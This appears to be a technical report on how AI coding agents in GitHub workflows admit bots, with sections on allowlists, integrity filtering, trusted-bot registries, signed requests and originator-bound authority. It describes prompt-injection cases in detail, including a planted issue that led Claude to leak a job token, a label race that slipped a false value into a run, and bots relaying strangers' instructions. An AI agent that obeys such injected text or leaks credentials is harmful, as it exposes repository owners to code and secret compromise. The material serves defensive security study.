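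Actions from the same vendor can have different bot policies. Anthropic also publishes `claude-code-base-action`, a simpler component that runs the same agent, and says it does not check the event actor. Wiz found no such checks in Anthropic's security-review action either. A maintainer who swaps one Anthropic action for another can therefore go from default deny to admitting all events without changing any setting that mentions bots.

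For actions without a check, Wiz advises maintainers to add a condition that lets a comment start the agent only if its author is an owner, member or collaborator. The condition would normally refuse apps too, since an app is none of these. A team that also wants to allow Renovate has to write an exception by hand and pick the right field to check.

OpenAI requires maintainers to name each bot they allow, but they can allow all people by putting an asterisk in `allow-users`. As Wang and colleagues point out, the issue-labelling workflow in OpenAI's own Codex repository does this, so anyone who opens an issue there can start Codex.

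Besides the role requirement, GitHub's Agentic Workflows have a default that limits the damage when an outsider steers a listed bot. According to GitHub, workflows that start on pull requests ignore those from forks unless maintainers list the forks they accept. An outsider who got Dependabot to refresh a pull request from a fork would therefore fail to start the agent, even if Dependabot were a listed bot. Maintainers can also turn this protection off with an asterisk.

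#### Messages from chat and ticket systems

Slack, Jira and PagerDuty can also start an Agentic Workflow. GitHub explains that the outside system sends GitHub a request with a stored token that can write to the repository. The request also includes the message's text.

The token identifies the account that owns it, whoever wrote the message. A check on the event actor therefore gives the same result whether the request passes on an engineer's Slack message or a monitoring bot's alert. None of the four policies can distinguish the two, so the team has to filter by author in Slack before the request goes out.

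GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference* describes an experimental alternative for the ticket systems Jira and Linear that lets a workflow select tickets by sender. This restores something like an allowlist, but it would not identify the customer behind a ticket that an intake account filed, because the sender would be the intake account.

### What happens when an action has no check

The survey by Wang and colleagues provides the best evidence on how much a default matters, although it counts prompt-injection flaws in general, not attacks through bots. It found caller checks in 21 of 1,033 AI-assisted actions and confirmed 496 exploitable workflows out of 13,392.

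Of the 1,033 actions, 160 run an agent with tools and 572 call a model in a more limited way, usually to get text back. The researchers used a language model to extract each action's properties and checked 100 of the results by hand, agreeing with 95.9% of the entries. Their analyser then flagged 519 workflows, and they rejected 23 as false alarms, leaving 496. That count is probably low, because they also found 13 real flaws in a sample of 400 alerts that only other tools had raised.

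If an action's developers leave the check to maintainers, the maintainers usually don't write one. Before accounting for checks, the analyser found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach a model and lead to something harmful. A check built into the action protected 335 of them. The maintainers of the other 546 had to supply their own protection, and only 27 of those workflows (about 5%) had an effective condition.

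The flaws are also spread very unevenly across actions. For each action, the share below is the survey's count of confirmed flaws divided by its count of workflows.

| Action | Built-in caller check | Workflows | Confirmed flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Gemini CLI action | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| `claude-code-base-action` | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| Codex action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
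| Claude action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The two Anthropic actions are the fairest comparison because they run the same agent. The version without a check had a flaw about 35 times as often. Some of that gap must come from how people use the two actions. A team that wants to answer strangers' issues needs an action that lets strangers in, so it may choose one without a check.

The figure for `ai-inference` needs more caution because that action only returns text, and nearly all its flaws arise when a later step acts on the text. Copying may also have multiplied the flaws. Wang and colleagues list 26 cases with maintainers' responses, and seven of these are in files called `summary.yml` that use `ai-inference`. But even with a generous allowance for both effects, the pattern favours checks that are on by default.

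### The case for letting bots in

The best reason to admit bots is that they do useful work when nobody is around. At Elastic, Claude repairs failed Renovate updates without waiting for a person to ask. A policy that admits no bots would end these automatic repairs.

But Elastic's arrangement needs only one bot. An allowlist that names Renovate permits the same overnight repairs as a policy that admits every bot, so the repairs are a reason to allow exceptions rather than to admit all bots by default. Admitting every bot is more useful than a list only when a team can't predict which bots it will need, for example in a company where many groups install their own apps.

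Claude may not review a bot's pull requests even after a team admits the bot. In Anthropic's standard review workflow, Claude skips pull requests that it judges not to need a review, and Anthropic gives automated ones as an example. A maintainer who allows Dependabot in order to get its updates reviewed should check that the reviews appear, because otherwise the team is taking on the risk without getting the reviews.

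Letting bots in also avoids breaking pipelines. The BPF team's code reviews, for example, stopped working when Anthropic extended its bot check to agent mode. A reviewer of the change had predicted that teams that use bots to start workflows would run into the new error and need guidance.

Default deny can break even a job that no outsider could influence. GitHub attributes a scheduled run to a repository user, usually the one who last changed the schedule. If a bot made that change, the Claude action refuses the run unless `allowed_bots` includes the bot. For example, a nightly report could stop running because an in-house bot had moved it by an hour.

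These problems are usually small. The BPF and Base44 teams each fixed theirs by adding names to a setting. The damage is greater when nobody notices the problem for a while, or when a failed check blocks an urgent security update from merging. A team can avoid most of the damage by looking through its recent runs for bot actors before turning on the check.

Companies also have to update the allowlist as they add and remove bots, and a company with 50 repositories may have 50 copies of it. Anthropic suggests that organisations define the Claude job once, as a reusable workflow that each repository calls. If the allowlist is in that shared file, the company has only one list to maintain, but a bot that only one repository needs can then start the agent in all of them.

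#### Letting a person decide

A team can also require a person to review a bot's request before admitting it. GitHub Agentic Workflows has a `manual-approval` setting that holds the run until a reviewer approves it. The setting applies to the whole workflow, so a team that wants to hold unknown bots but let Renovate through needs two workflows.

A label can do a similar job. The bot files an issue, and a maintainer reads it and adds a label that starts the agent. The event actor is then a person with write access, so the team needs no exception for the bot. OpenAI describes this arrangement for outsiders' issues but cautions that the agent still receives untrusted text. A maintainer who skims a plausible bug report may miss an instruction inside it, especially a hidden one.

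Both methods give up the overnight repair, which was the main reason to involve the bot. They suit jobs where an hour's delay doesn't matter.

### Loops

Anthropic says it refuses bots to prevent loops in which a correction that Claude pushes to a pull request starts Claude again, costing money each time.

To prevent loops, GitHub normally keeps the built-in workflow token from starting further workflows, which also stops automated tests from running on the agent's changes. Anthropic avoids this by having Claude act through its own GitHub App unless maintainers supply another token. Claude's commits then trigger tests, but they also trigger any workflow that starts Claude. Because this setup bypasses GitHub's loop protection, the action needs its own check.

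Refusing bots by default stops this loop, because Claude's own account is a bot that isn't on the allowlist. The loop returns if a maintainer allows every bot with an asterisk. It also returns if a maintainer adds Claude's account to the list, which they might do to let one Claude workflow hand work to another.

Loops are a weak argument for refusing all bots, though. They give a team a strong reason to refuse other agents, but little reason to refuse dependency updaters, since a review from Claude wouldn't normally cause Renovate to open another update. Refusing only the agent's own account would prevent the loop just described. To also prevent a loop between two agents, such as a reviewer and a fixer that keep responding to each other, a team could refuse both accounts.

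Refusing bots by default also misses agents that push with a person's token. The push appears to come from that person, so the check for bots lets it start the next run.

Limits on a single run do little to stop a loop. Agentic Workflows stop a run after 500 turns (exchanges with the model) by default, according to GitHub's *Frontmatter*, but each new run starts its own count. Limits on concurrent runs don't help either if each run starts after the last has finished. The `skip-if-match` setting is more useful. It lets a workflow search the repository first and skip the run if it finds, say, an open pull request from the previous one. This can break a loop whichever account caused the event, without requiring the team to refuse any bots.

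### Unknown apps and visible mistakes

The security argument for default deny is that a team can't assess an app that doesn't exist yet. If the check refuses unknown bots, an app that a stranger registers tomorrow can't start the agent, even if the team never hears about it. A list of forbidden bots doesn't give this protection, because the stranger can always register another app that isn't on the list.

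Refusing bots by default works only if the code does what the documentation describes, and the "[bot]" exemption in the Claude action showed that it may not. The default reduces the accounts an attacker can use from any app on GitHub to the few bots already on the list. This is a large gain on a public repository, but it doesn't help if the attacker can steer one of those bots.

Mistakes also tend to be easier to notice under default deny. If a team forgets to list a bot it needs, the run fails and somebody asks why. When bots are allowed by default, forgetting to exclude an unwanted one causes no visible failure, and the first sign of trouble may be an attack. The BPF team is an example of both, since it learned that it had relied on a missing check only when its reviews stopped.

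Some refusals are easier to notice than others, depending on where the check sits. When the Claude action refuses a bot, it marks the run as failed. A condition in the workflow file, like the one Wiz recommends, makes GitHub skip the job, which looks much like a job that had nothing to do. A team that writes its own conditions could miss a wrongly refused bot for weeks, which is inconvenient but safer than missing a wrongly admitted one.

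### Do strict defaults push users towards wildcards?

Critics can argue that a strict default could leave more repositories open than a moderate one, if enough maintainers respond to it by allowing every bot. When a pipeline has just failed, the maintainer wants it to work again, and allowing all bots with an asterisk is quicker than finding out which ones matter.

Vendors' own advice gives the argument some support. The reviewer who foresaw the new errors in the Claude action proposed documenting two remedies: a list of specific bots, or an asterisk, labeled "use with caution". When the Codex action blocks a run, OpenAI advises maintainers to adjust `allow-users` or `allow-bots` if they need to admit service accounts. People read such advice when a run has just failed and they are most inclined to choose the quickest fix.

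The documented cases point the other way. The BPF and Base44 teams both listed their bots by name. Wiz found that exempting Dependabot was more common than admitting all bots. The example in Anthropic's setup instructions names Dependabot and Renovate, and people often copy examples. Two teams and an informal search are not much evidence, but they suggest that most maintainers will list specific bots if they know which names to use.

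OpenAI and Anthropic have both used wildcards for people in workflows that sort issues. Tenki, a company that sells code-review software, calls Anthropic's wildcard a configuration error. These workflows are meant to read what strangers write, and no list could name every stranger in advance. Teams seem to choose wildcards when they can't write a complete list, but they nearly always can for bots.

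OpenAI's refusal to accept an asterisk for bots is therefore only a small inconvenience, since a team with ten bots can type ten names. Anthropic still accepts an asterisk and tells maintainers who need one to give the workflow only the minimum permissions. OpenAI's choice is better for public repositories, but Anthropic's is defensible for a private repository with many in-house bots.

#### Personal tokens

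One way around a strict default is worse than the wildcard but gets less attention. Anthropic's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* covers the case where a maintainer's automated workflow mentions @claude and gets no response. GitHub's loop protection causes this because the comment came from the built-in workflow account. Anthropic suggests posting the comment with a personal access token, "which will act as a regular user", or with a token from the team's own app.

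A comment posted with an app's token still comes from a bot, so the team has to add that bot to `allowed_bots`. If the workflow uses a personal token instead, the comment appears to come from the token's owner. As long as that person has write access, the comment passes both of the Claude action's checks, even if `allowed_bots` is empty. GitHub recommends a personal token for the related problem of getting tests to run on pull requests that an agent has opened.

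Having a script post under an engineer's name is the easiest solution for the maintainer, since it needs no exception and produces no warning. But it is less secure than an asterisk, which a reviewer or scanner can at least find in the workflow file. The only one of the four policies that would identify the script as a bot admits everything anyway. If the script passes on text from a contact form, the agent receives a stranger's words that appear to come from a trusted colleague.

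No source reports how many teams do this, so it is hard to tell whether strict defaults cause much of it. GitHub's loop protection would lead some teams to use personal tokens even if every agent accepted every bot. But a team that refuses bots by default should look for these tokens before it relies on its allowlist, and move each script that uses one to an app with its own name.

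## What a registry of trusted bots records and checks

A bot trust registry is, broadly, a maintained record of approved bots and service accounts, including what each may do and how to verify it, though the term has no standard meaning. Most teams have only the simplest form, a few account names in a workflow file. Some organisations keep a central list that many repositories share. The most elaborate form, still in development, is a signed public directory that lets a website recognise a bot it has never encountered.

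### From names in a file to a central list

A setting such as `allowed_bots` is easy to find and review, but it records only names. Someone who finds `renovate[bot]` in the list two years later can't tell who asked for the exception or whether anybody still needs it. If an attacker takes over the bot, the company may have to edit every repository's copy of the list while the attacker is still using the bot.

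GitHub's Agentic Workflows lets a security team store some lists centrally, including one of trusted users and one of blocked users. They are stored as organisation variables, which are named values that workflows read when they run. These two lists affect whose text an agent may read, not who may start it. GitHub combines each central list with the matching list in the workflow file, so an account counts as trusted or blocked if either list names it.

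That rule works well for blocking, since one edit can hide a stolen account's posts from agents across the organisation. It works less well for trust, because if a repository's maintainers have trusted someone, the security team can overrule them only by blocking that person outright. Requiring a trusted bot's name to be on both lists would be safer, since neither the security team nor the maintainers could then admit it alone.

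### What an entry holds

The company whose bot opens a ticket when overnight tests fail could record the bot as follows. The details are invented, and the entry is written as if the company keeps its tickets as GitHub issues.

| Field | Sample entry | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed identifier | Bot account number 900000017 (`nightly-tests[bot]`) | A stranger registers an abandoned name and inherits its trust |
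| Owner | Build tools team | The bot's creator leaves and nobody maintains the entry |
| Purpose | Report failed overnight tests; passes on test output only | The bot also relays strangers' messages and nobody notices |
| Permitted events | Opening an issue | An outsider steers the bot into starting the agent some other way |
| Permitted repositories | `shop-backend` | One stolen bot can start agents throughout the company |
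| Verification method | Match the issue author's number and confirm that the app is installed | The check reads a field that an outsider can influence |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027 | The bot keeps its access after the team stops using it |
| Revocation contact | Security on-call phone, with authority to suspend the app | Staff notice a theft but can't find anyone able to stop it |

Filling in the purpose would probably have exposed the problem with the company's bot, because somebody would have had to find out what else it did and would have discovered the contact form.

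Software can check the identifier, event, repository and expiry date. The other fields are mainly for people to read. Settings such as `allowed_bots` accept only names, so a team has to write the remaining checks itself. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the team can put these checks in a job that runs before the agent and make the agent's job depend on the result.

GitHub lets maintainers switch off a particular threat-detection rule, but they have to give a reason and can set an end date, after which the rule applies again. A bot's entry can work the same way, with the bot losing access unless its owner renews the entry.

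### Admission, change and emergency removal

To add a bot to the registry, its owner proposes an entry and someone else reviews it. The reviewer independently looks up the account number and installation record, then reads the bot's settings to find every source of text it passes on. In the example, the reviewer would ask the owner to split the bot into two accounts, one that reports test failures and can start the agent, and another that handles the contact form without being able to start the agent.

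Adding a duty, event or repository gives the bot more influence, so the change needs the same review. A scheduled credential replacement doesn't need that review as long as the bot's identifier and permissions stay the same.

An emergency removal has to be quicker than either:

1. The security team adds the account to the central blocked list, which hides its posts from agents that start afterwards.
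2. The team removes the bot from every list of accounts that may start an agent.
3. The revocation contact suspends the app and revokes its credentials.
4. The team cancels any runs the bot started and checks what recent runs changed.

Revoking a bot's stolen token leaves the thief's tickets in the queue, but adding the bot's account to the blocked list stops agents from fetching them from GitHub. The block also hides the bot's legitimate reports, so the team will eventually want to lift it. Before doing so, the team should delete the thief's posts.

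This protection doesn't fully cover steps that run before the agent. Those steps go through a separate proxy, which applies the workflow's minimum trust level but not its blocked list. If one of them saves recent comments to a file, the agent may still read the thief's text there.

### Who may edit the list, and what happens when it is unavailable

Anyone who can edit the registry can let any bot start the agents that rely on it, so neither the listed bots nor the agents should be able to change it. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over one listed bot could add another, and an outsider who manipulates an agent could get it to approve their own bot.

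If the list is an ordinary file in a repository, the bots on it may be able to edit it, because they often push code there. A separate repository where a second person must approve every change is safer. An organisation variable can also keep the list away from bots that push code, but changing a variable doesn't involve a pull request, so the team has to arrange the review separately.

The team also has to decide what the check does if it can't reach a central list. If the check admits the bot, an attacker who can interrupt the lookup can get past it. If it refuses, an outage stops the overnight repairs. A reasonable compromise is to use the last good copy for a short fixed period, perhaps an hour, and then refuse. A bot the team has just removed could then keep its access for up to an hour.

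In a comparable case, GitHub Agentic Workflows have an optional daily limit on AI spending. If GitHub can't work out the past day's total, the run fails by default, but maintainers can choose to let it continue with a warning.

### How GitHub decides whose text an agent may read

GitHub does this with a system called integrity filtering. When an agent asks GitHub for a list of issues, for example, a gateway between them assigns each issue a trust level and removes those below the workflow's minimum before passing the list to the agent. The gateway logs what it removed, so maintainers can see whether the filter is too strict.

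The filter screens content by its source rather than its wording. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, explains that attackers can rephrase hostile text or split it between fields. A filter based on wording that was strict enough to catch all hostile text would also block too much legitimate text.

There are five levels, from highest to lowest:

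| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Content from owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from branches of the same public repository; everything in a private repository; content from recognised bots and trusted users |
| `unapproved` | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
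| `none` | Everything else, such as an issue from someone with no connection to the repository |
| `blocked` | Anything from an account on the blocked list |

Maintainers can set the minimum to any of the first four levels, and the agent sees content at that level or above. The default for public repositories is `approved`. Private repositories have no filter unless maintainers add one. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, recommends `unapproved` for agents that sort issues and `approved` or `merged` for agents that change code.

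#### How bots rank

A recognised bot ranks as `approved`, the same level as a maintainer. GitHub's built-in list includes Dependabot, Copilot and the account behind the built-in workflow token. Maintainers can add others, such as Renovate, with the `trusted-bots` setting. According to GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, this setting can't remove a built-in entry. A team that worries about the release notes Dependabot copies can block Dependabot's account, since blocking overrides every other rule.

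The level depends on who posted the text, so text that a bot copies takes the bot's level. Suppose a stranger opens an issue and a workflow uses the built-in token to post a comment quoting it. The issue ranks as `none`, but the quoted text in the comment ranks as `approved`.

Private repositories have a similar problem. Everything in a private repository ranks as `approved`, so a ticket that the example company's bot created from the contact form would too. Even if the company set the filter to `approved`, the agent would still see the stranger's message.

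GitHub Next describes trust as coming from maintainers' endorsement, but maintainers sometimes let bots merge updates. Pull requests like the malicious axios updates that bots merged would reach `merged`, the highest trust level, although nobody had endorsed them.

#### Trusted users, blocked users and labels

Maintainers can also change the level of one person's content or of a single item. Marking a user as trusted raises their content to `approved`, which is useful for a contractor GitHub would otherwise treat as an ordinary contributor. An approval label raises an issue or pull request to `approved`, and a refusal label lowers it to `none`.

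If *b* is the level an item would have without these adjustments, the gateway applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the blocked list, the level is `blocked`.
2. If the item has a refusal label, the level is `none`.
3. If the author is a trusted user, the level is max(*b*, `approved`).
4. If the item has an approval label, the level is max(*b*, `approved`).
5. Otherwise, the level is *b*.

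Max means the higher of the two levels, so a trusted user's merged pull request stays at `merged`. The next table shows how the rules apply in a public repository with the default minimum.

| Item | Starting level | Final level | Visible to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's issue | `none` | `none` | No |
| Stranger's issue with an approval label | `none` | `approved` | Yes |
| Stranger's issue with both kinds of label | `none` | `none` | No |
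| Issue from a contractor on the trusted list | `unapproved` | `approved` | Yes |
| Blocked bot's issue with an approval label | `approved` | `blocked` | No |

If maintainers set the minimum to `none`, a refusal label hides nothing, and only the blocked list removes content.

The rules check whether an item has a label, not who added it. GitHub recommends running a triage agent that reads and labels contributors' issues before more powerful agents act on them. If the triage agent can add the approval label, an attacker could write an issue that gets it to do so, and the more powerful agent would then treat the issue as approved, so teams should let only people add that label.

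Maintainers can also turn on approval by emoji reaction. A thumbs-up or heart raises an item to `approved`, while a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to `none`. Unlike the label rules, this feature checks who reacted, and by default it counts only reactions from owners, members and collaborators. But people use reactions casually, so a maintainer may unintentionally approve a bug report's text for the agent by giving the report a thumbs-up to agree with it.

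#### What the filter cannot see

GitHub Next acknowledges that if someone steals a maintainer's account, the thief's comments still rank as `approved`. Comments from a stolen trusted bot account also rank as `approved` until the team blocks the bot.

The filter also covers only what the agent or an earlier step requests from GitHub. If a workflow pastes an issue's text straight into the prompt, or the agent opens a file in the job's copy of the repository, that text may bypass the gateway.

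GitHub Next built the filter on a general method called decentralised information flow control. One component, called a guard, is written specifically for GitHub and attaches trust labels to its content. A second component compares those labels with the minimum trust level set for the agent, and works the same way whatever the labels mean. GitHub could therefore add support for Jira or Slack by writing a new guard for each. The method can also stop private data from flowing to public places, but when GitHub Next described the system, the system tracked such flows without blocking them.

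### Starting an agent and having it read your text

GitHub Agentic Workflows has two bot lists that are easy to confuse. The `bots` setting lists bots that may start an agent without the usual repository role, and `trusted-bots` lists bots whose text counts as approved. A third setting, `skip-bots`, stops named accounts from starting a run.

The combinations have different effects. Suppose an in-house bot opens an issue in a public repository with the default filter.

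| | On `trusted-bots` | Not on `trusted-bots` |
|---|---|---|
| On `bots` | The issue starts the agent, which can read it | The issue starts the agent, which may be unable to fetch it |
| Not on `bots` | The issue starts nothing, but the agent can read it in a later run | The issue starts nothing and the filter hides it |

GitHub trusts Dependabot's text by default, but a team has to list the bot before it can start an agent under the bot exception.

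A registry should record separately whether a bot may start an agent and whether the agent may read the bot's text. A bot that can start an agent chooses when it runs, possibly at night when nobody is watching. Teams shouldn't treat the permission to be read as harmless, because the bot's text can influence what the agent does. Someone attempting prompt injection always needs the agent to read their text, but can often wait for somebody else to start the agent.

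### Signed requests and public directories

GitHub identifies the account behind each event, but a company that lets bots contact its agent directly over the web has to identify them itself. It could check the name a bot gives or the IP address it uses, but anyone can copy the name, and many customers of a cloud provider may share the address.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose using signatures instead. Their draft comes from a working group of the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, and is part of an effort called Web Bot Auth. It works as follows:

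1. The bot's operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
2. The bot signs each request with the private key and includes the address.
3. The receiving site fetches the public key from the address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the parts of the request it covers. As Meunier and Major point out, it doesn't show who runs the bot, whether the bot is benign or whether the request is authorised. If the contact-form bot signed its tickets, its signature on the stranger's ticket would be as valid as any other.

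A signature may not cover the instruction, because the draft requires it to cover only the receiving site's address. Anyone who captures a signature that covers only the address can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. Meunier and Major left the body optional because most bots only fetch pages, and those requests have no body. A request to an AI agent usually carries its instruction in the body, so a site that accepts such requests should require a signature that covers the body. It should also reject any signature it has already seen.

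A bot's identifier is its web address rather than its key, so the bot keeps its reputation when its operator changes keys. The operator publishes the new key alongside the old one, then removes the old one. But anyone who gains control of the address also gains the bot's identity. For example, if the operator lets the domain lapse, a stranger can buy it and publish a new key there.

Sites also need to store each key with the address where it was published. If a site looks up keys without checking their addresses, an attacker can publish a key at their own address, wait for the site to save it, and then sign a request that names a trusted bot's address. The site finds the saved key and attributes the request to the trusted bot. The bot's operator can't detect this because the site never contacts the operator's address.

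#### Revocation and outages

The draft has no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can remove a stolen key from the published set, but each site keeps accepting it until its saved copy of the set expires, which would take up to a day with the draft's example settings. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy. These limit how long a thief can reuse a captured signature, but a thief who has the key can keep making new ones. A company that uses this system to start agents therefore needs its own blocklist, which it can change immediately.

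Sites have to treat a missing key differently from an unreachable directory. If the directory no longer lists the key, the operator has removed it, and the site should stop accepting it. If the site can't reach the directory, it should keep using its saved copy, because otherwise one outage would cut off the bot everywhere. If the site has no saved copy, the draft calls the request "unverified" and lets the site decide what to do. Refusing is safer when the request would start an agent.

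#### Cloudflare's registry format

A site still has to learn which web addresses belong to bots it might want to admit. *Beyond IP lists* (2025), from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, proposes listing them in a registry. The registry is a plain text file with one address per line, each leading to a bot's keys. Anyone can publish a registry, and a site can import several. Cloudflare publishes a registry of the bots it trusts, and requires a contact method before it will class a bot as verified.

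*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) adds a "card" on which an operator can give the bot's name, purpose, contact details and expected request rate. The draft forbids sites from treating the card's claims about the bot's behaviour as verified, because the operator writes them. It also recommends that whoever runs a registry sign it. Registries can send notices when they add or remove a bot, but a site has to confirm each notice by fetching the registry or entry again.

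A public directory can therefore supply the identifier, verification method and contact for a company's own entry, but the company has to set the permitted events and repositories itself, because they depend on what it wants the bot to do. Guerreiro and colleagues designed the card mainly for bots that visit websites, and a bot's good reputation as a web crawler doesn't justify letting it instruct an agent that can push code.

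### Does a registry concentrate trust?

The main objection to a registry is that it creates a single place to attack. Someone who can add an entry may be able to use agents across an organisation without compromising each repository's list. If the registry is public, attackers can also use it to find bots worth taking over. GitHub's built-in list has an even wider reach, because any bot GitHub adds to it becomes trusted in other organisations' workflows too.

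Each additional bot also gives attackers another chance. If *n* bots each have a probability *p* of being compromised in a year, and the compromises are independent, the probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This illustrative calculation uses *p* = 1%, which is an assumption and not a measured rate:

| Bots on the list | Chance that at least one is compromised in a year |
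|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

The bots' independence is doubtful in practice, because they often share credentials. In Agentic Workflows, for example, maintainers can put a GitHub App's key in a shared file, and every workflow that imports the file uses that key unless it sets its own.

If ten bots each have their own key, and each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one bot is compromised is 9.6%. If all ten depend on one key with the same 1% chance of theft, that chance falls to 1%, but a single theft compromises all ten. The expected number of compromised bots is 0.1 a year in both cases.

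The 1% is probably too low for a shared key, though, because any workflow that uses the key can leak it. If each of the 33 workflows known to have used aqua-bot's token had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak would be about 28%. Ten bots sharing a credential with that risk would be worse on both measures than ten bots with separate credentials.

A shared credential also makes removal harder. In October 2025, Amazon's AgentCore Browser, a service that lets AI agents use websites, signed requests with one key for all its customers, so a site could not use the signature to block one customer's agent without blocking everyone else's. Amazon planned to give each customer a separate key once the protocol matured.

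A bad edit to the registry is dangerous, as the objection says, but removing the registry would not remove the trust. A company whose 50 workflow files all admit Renovate already depends on it, and will find it harder to block Renovate in an emergency than if it used a registry. The company can limit the damage from a bad edit and still remove bots centrally if the security team can block a bot without approval but needs the repository's maintainers to agree before admitting one. Importing several public registries increases the risk if the company admits any bot listed on any of them, because each curator can then let a bot in.

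The calculation is also a reason to enforce expiry dates. Cutting a list from ten bots to five lowers the chance of a compromise from 9.6% to 4.9%. Halving every bot's individual risk would have about the same effect, but deleting five unused entries is usually much less work.

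## Limiting what an approved bot can cause

An allowlist cannot help when a genuine, approved bot delivers a malicious instruction, as with the contact-form ticket or a ticket that a thief files before anyone notices the theft. Filtering by source doesn't help much either. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) describes closing a gap that had exempted some public repositories from integrity filtering, but a trusted bot's text still passes that filter.

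The team can still limit the run itself by tying the agent's authority to whoever is behind the request, preventing the request from changing after the check, giving the agent fewer permissions, or having a person approve its actions.

### Acting only with the originator's authority

Siu and colleagues think an agent should act with the permissions of the user who asked, not its own. When a bot delivers the request, the limits of three parties matter. Let *O* be the actions the originator is entitled to cause, *B* the actions the company lets the bot's events cause, and *A* the actions the agent can perform. The run may then do only what is in all three sets:

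*O* ∩ *B* ∩ *A*

As in Gallo's definition, *O* and *B* include everything each party may cause, not only what it can do itself. The company's nightly-test bot cannot push code. If *B* contained only the bot's own permissions, the agent could not push a fix, and the overnight repairs would stop.

Suppose the company works out these sets for two of the bot's tickets. One reports a failure in tests that the build team scheduled, so the build team is the originator. The other passes on a stranger's message from the contact form. In this version, the agent can also publish releases, which it normally does only when an engineer asks.

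| Action | Build team (*O*) | Stranger (*O*) | Bot (*B*) | Agent (*A*) | Test-failure ticket | Contact-form ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the code | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Refused |
| Push a fix | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Refused |
| Read the deployment key | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Refused |
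| Publish a release | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refused | Refused |
| Restart the test server | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refused | Refused |

The overnight repair still works. The stranger's message may still fool the model, but the agent can only reply to that message, and it doesn't have the code or the key to include in the reply. This protection works even if nobody recognises the injection.

GitHub offers a version of this for two parties. An app can act for a person through a user access token, which, according to GitHub, has only the permissions that both the person and the app have. If the app can write to a repository but the person can only read it, the token allows only reading. If the app has access to repositories A and B and the person has access to B and C, the token gives access only to B.

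This works less well for bots. According to GitHub, each member of an organisation has to authorise the app before it can act for them, but a stranger who fills in a web form may have no GitHub account, and no particular person triggers a scheduled test. GitHub also attributes what the app does with the token to the person who authorised it, so a comment posted with the token can get past a bot check, just like one posted with a personal access token.

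#### When the originator is unknown

If the bot discards the source of a message, the company cannot work out *O*. Treating every unknown originator as a stranger would give the test-failure ticket the same treatment as the contact-form ticket, and the repairs would stop. Assuming that the build team is behind every ticket would give the stranger access to the key. The company therefore has to make the bot record its sources or split the bot into two accounts.

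Dependency updates are difficult even when the source of each piece of text in the prompt is known, because the maintainers who write a package's release notes have no authority in the project receiving the update. When a prompt contains text from several parties, the safe rule is to let the agent do only what every one of them is allowed to cause. The project might decide that a package's maintainers may cause a review comment but not a commit. An agent like Elastic's, which commits fixes, would then lose its main function. Hiding the release notes from the agent might not keep the maintainers' text out of its prompt, because the log of a failed build can include messages printed by the new package.

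Tracing every effect to the request that caused it is not enough to rule out a confused deputy. Gallo's proof also requires that new authority come only from a gate that the bots and agents do not control, and that they have no other authority. An ordinary GitHub workflow fails the last requirement because its secrets are available to the job no matter who started it.

*Delegation Without Trust* recommends a cryptographic record that traces each party's authority back to a grant by a person. That record would look valid in the contact-form attack, because the company did approve the bot and give the agent the key. Surapani and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping two records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the content came from, and checking both whenever the agent calls a tool. The contact-form bot would fail the second check, provided it had kept the source of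 the message.

### Fixing the input at the moment of the check

Tying authority to the originator only works if the agent reads what the originator wrote. On GitHub, someone else may be able to edit an issue after the trigger check passes but before the agent fetches its text.

RyotaK used this gap in the Claude action. A GitHub token with the `issues: write` permission can edit anyone's issues, including a maintainer's. Anthropic's documentation had given an issue-labelling workflow with only this permission as an example of one limited enough to open to strangers. The attack began with such a workflow, where a planted issue led Claude to reveal the job's token in a public summary of the run. The attacker then waited for a maintainer, whom the check would approve, to mention @claude in an issue, and used the token to put their own text in that issue before Claude read it.

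The account that edits a request doesn't have to be allowed to start Claude. An attacker who takes over a triage bot with `issues: write` could therefore rewrite a maintainer's request even if the bot isn't on any allowlist.

Since version 1.0.94 at the latest, the action has ignored issues and comments edited after the trigger.

#### Moving the cutoff

That protection depends on the action knowing when the authorised event happened. In August 2026 the security company CodeAnt reported a way to change the answer when a label starts the run. The attacker needs GitHub's triage role, which lets a collaborator comment and manage labels but not change code. Jha, in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, gives this sequence:

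1. At 10:01 a maintainer applies the label that starts Claude. The action confirms that the maintainer has write access.
2. At 10:02 the triage collaborator posts a comment, which is too late for this run to include.
3. At 10:03 the collaborator removes the label and applies it again.
4. The maintainer's run, which is still preparing its prompt, looks through the issue's history for the event that started it. It picks the newest event with the same label, so it takes 10:03 as its starting time and includes the comment.

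The action would have refused to start a run for the collaborator, but it did not check that the person who applied the label at 10:03 was the one it had approved at 10:01.

In CodeAnt's test, the maintainer had asked Claude to copy the latest release-approval value into a file. The collaborator's comment supplied a false value, and the run committed and pushed it. The researchers ran the action's code but simulated GitHub's responses and the model, so the test shows how the comment got into the prompt, not how often a real model would use it. However, the comment contained only a value and no instructions, so little in it would lead a real model to reject it, and better resistance to prompt injection would not help.

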